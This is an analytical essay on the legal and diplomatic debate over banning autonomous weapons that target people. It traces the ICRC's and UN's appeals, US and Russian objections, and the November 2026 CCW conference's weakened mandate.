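IHL allows armed forces to attack enemy combatants unless they are hors de combat or otherwise protected, as medics are. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would outlaw one way of killing people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. The draft articles that the United States supports reflect this by prohibiting weapons designed to target civilians but not those designed to target combatants. The United States adds that the law does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, because that duty falls on the people who use it. On this view, an officer who sends an anti-personnel weapon against a trench full of enemy soldiers has already made the judgement the law requires.

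The ICRC replies first that such a judgement can be out of date within seconds. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much the same to a sensor as one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire. States also disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC's 2025 paper added an argument that was not in its 2021 position, based on the rule against conducting hostilities so that there are no survivors. An army could violate this rule by releasing a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or wounds, because the weapons may keep striking people who are already out of the fight.

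For parts of this reply, the ICRC cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow on the difficulty of recognising surrender and the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu on the point about survivors. But Nasu wrote only that it would be contrary to the rule to deploy such weapons without the capability to identify and spare the victims of war. That does not rule out a weapon with this capability, which the ICRC would still ban.

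An opponent can also point out that IHL permits a commander to shell the trench without being able to see who inside it has just been wounded. But shells land soon after the decision, at a place the commander chose, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours and pick out people one by one, including some who were fighting at launch and have since surrendered. This difference is small for a single short strike on a position the commander can see, so the legal case for a total ban is weakest there.

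The ICRC's second reply, which holds even if some uses would be lawful, is that states have often banned weapons that the general rules of IHL did not absolutely prohibit, after weighing their military value against the risks. It gives several examples of treaties that protect people more than objects, such as those that ban anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and blinding lasers but not lasers used against equipment. The ICRC acknowledges that the prohibitions on exploding bullets and blinding lasers respond to the injuries those weapons cause. Mines are a closer precedent for autonomous weapons, because the problem with both is that the victim sets off the weapon.

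This effectively concedes that the ban goes beyond existing IHL and leaves states to choose whether to adopt it. The objection then gives them no reason to refuse. It shows only that they are not yet obliged to adopt the ban, which the ICRC doesn't dispute.

### Whether a treaty would work without the major powers

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the US government feared one would hamper the countries that comply, and according to the Lieber Institute article, American delegates regularly point to adversaries "who face no such constraints". The United States also warned that talks without all interested states, or without the consensus rule, could produce divergent sets of rules.

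Spoljaric answered this in Vienna. She said that states had adopted seven new IHL treaties in three decades and that these were saving lives "even if they are not ratified by all states", because they had influenced government policies and the choices of the defence industry. This is plausible, since a manufacturer that loses most of its customers may stop making a weapon, and a government outside the treaty may be reluctant to use one that its allies have outlawed. The ICRC's best evidence is the large fall in the number of mine victims since the 1997 ban, which several military powers never joined.

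The same paper contains the best evidence for the other side. The ICRC wrote that military powers are reluctant to give up mines "before potential adversaries do", and that the same reluctance holds back nuclear disarmament. The ICRC concludes that states should act before they field the weapons, when they have less to give up. That advice gets harder to follow each year. In Vienna, Spoljaric mentioned hard-to-verify allegations that autonomous weapons were already being used in current conflicts, and in May 2025 she said the time for effective rules was "rapidly shrinking".

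The effect on industry may also be weaker than it was for mines. A factory that stops making anti-personnel mines gives up a product, but a drone maker could sell treaty members a version without the banned targeting software and sell the full version elsewhere. Autonomous weapons could also be more useful to armies than mines were, particularly against an enemy who jams communications, so states would be more tempted to stay outside the treaty.

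The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, but voting for a resolution does not commit a government to join a treaty. A treaty without the major powers could still restrain many armies and make it harder for armed groups to buy autonomous weapons from member states. At first, though, it would do little to limit the arsenals of the states with the most money to build them.

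## The 2026 deadline and the failure to open treaty negotiations

In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. By the summer of 2026, states had not started negotiating. The expert group had one session left under its mandate, and the CCW's review conference in November was governments' next chance to agree to negotiate there.

### The appeal of 25 August 2026

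Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of people by machines. They wanted negotiations to begin at once and called the November conference the "clearest path available" for states to take that decision. They set no end date, whereas in 2023 they had set a deadline without naming a forum. Three days later the ICRC asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027, so it had already accepted that the original deadline would pass.

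The appeal calls for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without spelling out either ban. It leaves out most of the detail in the 2023 appeal, including the description of unpredictable weapons, the condemnation of machine learning, the list of limits and the sentence about machines with the power and discretion to take lives. The red line clearly refers to weapons that target people, but Guterres and Spoljaric did not ask for a ban on them. The shorter text avoids the ambiguities of the 2023 appeal but contains no wording that negotiators could copy into a treaty.

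Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, was more specific. He told reporters the same day that two bans were essential, according to *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026). One would cover weapons whose effects operators "cannot adequately predict", and the other would cover weapons that directly target human beings. The word "adequately", like "sufficiently" in 2021, makes clear that the ICRC was not trying to outlaw every weapon with some uncertainty about its effects. Gisel also stressed that it was not seeking a ban on all autonomous weapons. Guterres had not signed this account of the ICRC's position, but in July he had again said that international law must ban machines that select a target and take a life without human control.

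Reports differed on whether armies were already using these weapons. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) said that the two organisations had not confirmed use on the battlefield, while Gisel told reporters that autonomous weapons were in use there and in broader environments than before. Larson's article distinguishes autonomous weapons in general from fully autonomous weapons aimed directly at people, of which experts knew of no confirmed use. This distinction may reconcile the two accounts. "Dangerously close" makes sense only for the second group, and only if that group excludes anti-personnel landmines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons.

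Guterres and Spoljaric also argued that scientists and engineers developing these systems had themselves raised the alarm. Such warnings are useful evidence about how reliable the technology is, but less useful for deciding whether a treaty should protect enemy soldiers from a weapon that works as intended, the question on which governments disagree most.

### What the ICRC wanted in the text

The ICRC had prepared for the conference with a short paper for governments in June. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks for a new CCW protocol prohibiting weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating IHL, "including" unpredictable ones and those that target humans directly. That wording bases both bans on legal risk. The ethical objection appears elsewhere in the paper, but a government that read only the proposed rule could argue that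 better sensors would reduce the risk, and therefore the need to ban weapons that target humans.

In the same paper, the ICRC responded to the claim that new weapons will be more precise and humane. It wrote that civilians in the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of the day had suffered "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes. This is a fair warning against trusting manufacturers' promises, but the ICRC did not separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of commanders' choices, heavy bombs or fighting in cities.

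On 28 August the ICRC published a more technical document for the expert group's last session, the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It responds to the draft report that the group's chair had circulated in July, and goes paragraph by paragraph through the draft's elements for a future instrument.

| Subject | ICRC paper, December 2025 | Expert group's draft, July 2026 | ICRC request, August 2026 |
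|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban if users cannot understand, predict and explain functioning and effects | Ban on use if effects cannot be "anticipated and limited as required by IHL" | Keep the draft's wording |
| Weapons that target people | Ban if designed or used to target humans directly | No ban | Ban if people trigger the weapon, or if its target profile represents them |
| Permitted targets | Only objects military by nature | No such limit | Restore the limit |
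| Human control | Supervision and deactivation as far as feasible, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as a fallback | Human judgement and control, with specific measures | Keep the measures in full |

On unpredictable weapons, the ICRC accepted less than it had asked for in 2025. The draft bans weapons based only on their effects. It lists predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability separately, among the requirements for how a weapon operates. An army using a weapon that tested well but could not be explained would break a requirement, but the weapon would not necessarily be banned. The ICRC treated the two provisions together as a way to apply the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and wanted to keep both.

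To ban weapons that target people, the ICRC proposed a new paragraph forbidding those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. This wording comes from its 2024 draft and is more exact than "target humans directly", the phrase in the 2025 paper. But the new paragraph mentions only development and use, while the 2024 version also covered production, stockpiling and transfer.

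The ICRC also expanded its argument for the ban. It returned to police use, which Spoljaric had raised in May 2025, and concluded that law enforcement use of autonomous weapons that target people would likely be incompatible with human rights law. It added that states, armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify such weapons and misuse them. These are reasons to stop the weapons from being made at all, since a rule on how armies use them would not apply to a criminal gang.

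The limit on targets was dropped more recently. Earlier versions of the rolling text, including those of May and December 2025, had restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but the July draft did not. The old limit protected civilian vehicles and may also have given people some indirect protection, because IHL applies the "by nature" test to objects. Without the limit or a ban, the draft had no specific rule against using these weapons to target people.

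In 2025 the ICRC called for a clause confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians, but it did not propose one in the working paper. The paper is therefore best read as a list of the changes the ICRC most wanted, and it refers readers to the 2025 paper for the rest. The ICRC then published its *Frequently asked questions* page on autonomous weapons on 8 October.

The ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations but said that the two omissions significantly undermined its effectiveness. Both statements can be true, since negotiators can add to a text once they start. But there was a tactical risk that a government that wanted no additions would quote only the first statement.

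### The expert group's report and the support behind it

The expert group adopted the report on its 2024 to 2026 sessions on 4 September (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who supports a treaty and followed the talks closely, called the result heavily watered down. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) compares it with November, when the two countries weakened a text through many small changes. The July draft was stronger and still had no ban on targeting people, so the adopted report is unlikely to contain one.

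Supporters of a treaty could still point to large numbers, but the numbers measure different things:

- In 2025, 164 states voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, which did not commit them to a treaty.
- Nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to a Swissinfo report that Ziegler reposted.
- More than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, by the count of Stop Killer Robots (2026).
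- About a dozen states at the November conference backed a one-year deadline for the negotiations, as Løvold reported.

The third figure is the most useful for judging what the CCW might have done, because it concerns an actual text and the states entitled to decide. It is just over half of the convention's 128 parties. But those states gave their support before the September report, so they may have had a stronger text in mind. None of the four figures shows how many governments would accept a ban on weapons that target people.

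### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 12 November, Spoljaric tried once more to influence the conference before it met, in a statement with a headline urging states to ensure that the future of warfare is not "handed over to machines" (ICRC, 2026). The next day the ICRC (2026) issued its recommendations to the conference.

Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's opening day, Monday 16 November. Much of the bargaining that followed was private, so the fullest public account is Løvold's, which relies partly on what delegates told him. He described successive drafts of the mandate, each weaker than the one before.

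| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
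| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority supported the first version. By Thursday its main parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on. The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework convention.

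The majority had already made its largest concession by 2:00 on Saturday, when the draft no longer promised a binding treaty but still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both were then removed. The phrase was the mandate's last remaining reference to the two-tier approach. None of the drafts that Løvold described named either of the ICRC's bans, but a mandate to write prohibitions would at least have obliged delegates to discuss what to prohibit. Russia's objection also went beyond the form of the instrument, since even a non-binding text could have contained prohibitions.

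Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected this was a bargaining tactic. The United States was less visible in the final hours but, according to Swissinfo, also opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold held the United States jointly responsible for weakening the text.

### Progress or failure

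The two-year mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, what it will prohibit, and whether the parties will adopt it as a protocol. The work proceeds by consensus, so any party can stop it at the drafting stage. A later CCW meeting would have to agree again before the result became binding law.

The Swiss foreign ministry nevertheless called the outcome "a significant step forward" in the release that Ziegler reposted. A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the proceedings, so the ministry had some reason to be generous. The claim has some basis, though. The expert group's previous task was to formulate a "set of elements of an instrument". Its successor has to produce the instrument itself, which gives delegates a reason to write complete rules and makes it harder to spend another two years on general principles.

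The verb "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian-backed resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the finished treaty. But that resolution specified a convention. The loss of "protocol" therefore matters more than the loss of "negotiate", because the CCW's mandate is only for "an instrument", which could be a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to good practice.

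Løvold quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying the technology. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, questioned whether the CCW was still a viable place to negotiate.

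The conference failed to deliver what Guterres and Spoljaric had called for in their 2023 and 2026 appeals. They had asked for negotiations on a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, but of those terms the mandate contains only "instrument". The Swiss reading is more persuasive as a description of how delegates could still use the mandate, though that depends on Russia and the United States accepting in 2027 or 2028 what they refused in 2026.

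### Negotiating outside the CCW

Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue new rules elsewhere. The main precedents are the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after it had produced rules they found too weak, or none at all. A conference that decides by vote, or admits only states that share its aim, can agree on a text without Russian or American consent.

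This route matters most for the ban on weapons that target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons could pass by consensus, at least in a mild form, because governments broadly agree that IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons. A ban on targeting people would require states to give up something they consider lawful. The draft articles that the United States supported before 2026 contained no such ban, and after November it is hard to see how one could pass in a forum where Washington has a veto.

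The drawback is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, an objection Spoljaric had already tried to answer in Vienna. The CCW's advantage is that it includes the major military powers, and in August she and Guterres had argued that its "painstaking work" must not be lost. States could take the expert group's text to another forum, so the drafting need not be wasted. Their own hesitation may be a bigger obstacle, because as long as the CCW has a mandate, a government that does not want to offend Washington or Moscow can say it is waiting for the result.

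Article 8 of the convention, which Stop Killer Robots had suggested using, also lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. That would take 65 of the 128 parties, and 66 said they were ready to negotiate on the group's text, so there might be enough votes. But many of those 66 have always worked by consensus in the CCW, and they may not be willing to force a conference on two nuclear powers even though they support negotiations.

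### The ICRC during and after the conference

The ICRC had repeated its warning on 18 November, while the delegates were still negotiating. Its statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, Spoljaric (2026) spoke at a high-level UN Security Council debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. The ICRC's headline for the published speech was that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control. Russia and the United States are permanent members of the Council.

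*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, argues that the world urgently needs a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons and that states should "revisit a specific prohibition". The ICRC hosts the blog for legal and policy debate, and posts there are not its formal position unless marked as such, but it has called for the same ban since 2021.
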